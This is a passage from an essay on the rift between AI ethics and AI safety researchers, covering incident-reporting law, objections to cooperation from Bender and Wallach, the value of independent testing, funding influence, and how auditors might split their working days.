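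Compulsory incident reports divide the two sides differently. A break-in like the one at the Australian Medicare portal happens at a particular time, and a company can report it within a set number of days. Discrimination in hiring rarely looks like an incident, because each rejected applicant receives an ordinary refusal and the pattern appears only when somebody compares thousands of decisions. A reporting law written with break-ins in mind would miss most of what AI ethics studies, even if it mentioned discrimination. To cover such harms, the law would have to require employers to report rejection rates regularly, whether or not anyone had complained.

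### Objections to bridging

Emily Bender rejects talk of a "schism", which implies that a single movement has split and could reunite. Sætra and Danaher quote her as saying that people who warn of existential risk are "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. In her view, they are powerful latecomers who ignore what critics of AI have been saying for years. The history partly supports her, since the two fields began separately, but fields can cooperate without a shared origin. Her objection is stronger where it concerns trust, because if the warnings of existential risk are a tactic, a joint policy makes that tactic respectable.

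The ethicist Wendell Wallach, of the Carnegie Council for Ethics in International Affairs, is also sceptical of the more futuristic worries, but he draws the opposite conclusion, warning against a "witch-hunt among would-be allies" and leaving people to judge for themselves who is sincere. Sætra and Danaher doubt that critics such as Bender, Gebru and Torres would ever fill in a risk grid, and see only a slim chance of a truce on a few policies.

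Separate lines of inquiry are also useful because two teams that work independently are less likely to make the same mistake. If each has a 30% chance of missing a fault and their methods are unrelated, both will miss it 9% of the time. If they adopt the same benchmark, the figure could rise to 30%. This is an argument against replacing the existing tests with Roytburg and Miller's combined test, but not against adding it to them. Stix and Maas do not want the communities to merge, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh accept that confrontation can expose whose evidence counts and who decides what gets funded.

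Money and power are harder to deal with. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh leave both out of their analysis but allow that they may be the main cause of the hostility. The richer partner can choose the shared problems, and a company can cite its work with ethicists without changing any product. Critics who distrust AI companies will also notice that Kasirzadeh, who is calling for cooperation, has affiliations that include Google DeepMind, though this does not make the findings wrong. One partial remedy would be to fund joint projects publicly and give both sides a veto over the topics.

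Even generous partners who trust each other would have to divide a budget. AlgorithmWatch takes long-term risks seriously but focuses its own work on the present and near future. Inspectors under the audit law would also have to set priorities. Suppose they have 1,000 working days a year, and it takes 20 days to check one employer's recruitment agent for discrimination and 100 to test one advanced model for dangerous behaviour. They could check 50 employers, test 10 models, or check 25 employers and test 5 models. Someone who represents rejected applicants and someone who fears a loss of control could agree on the whole law and still disagree about how to spend those days. Parliament would still have to choose the split if it fixed a minimum share for each kind of audit in advance, but the two sides would then fight over it once rather than every year.
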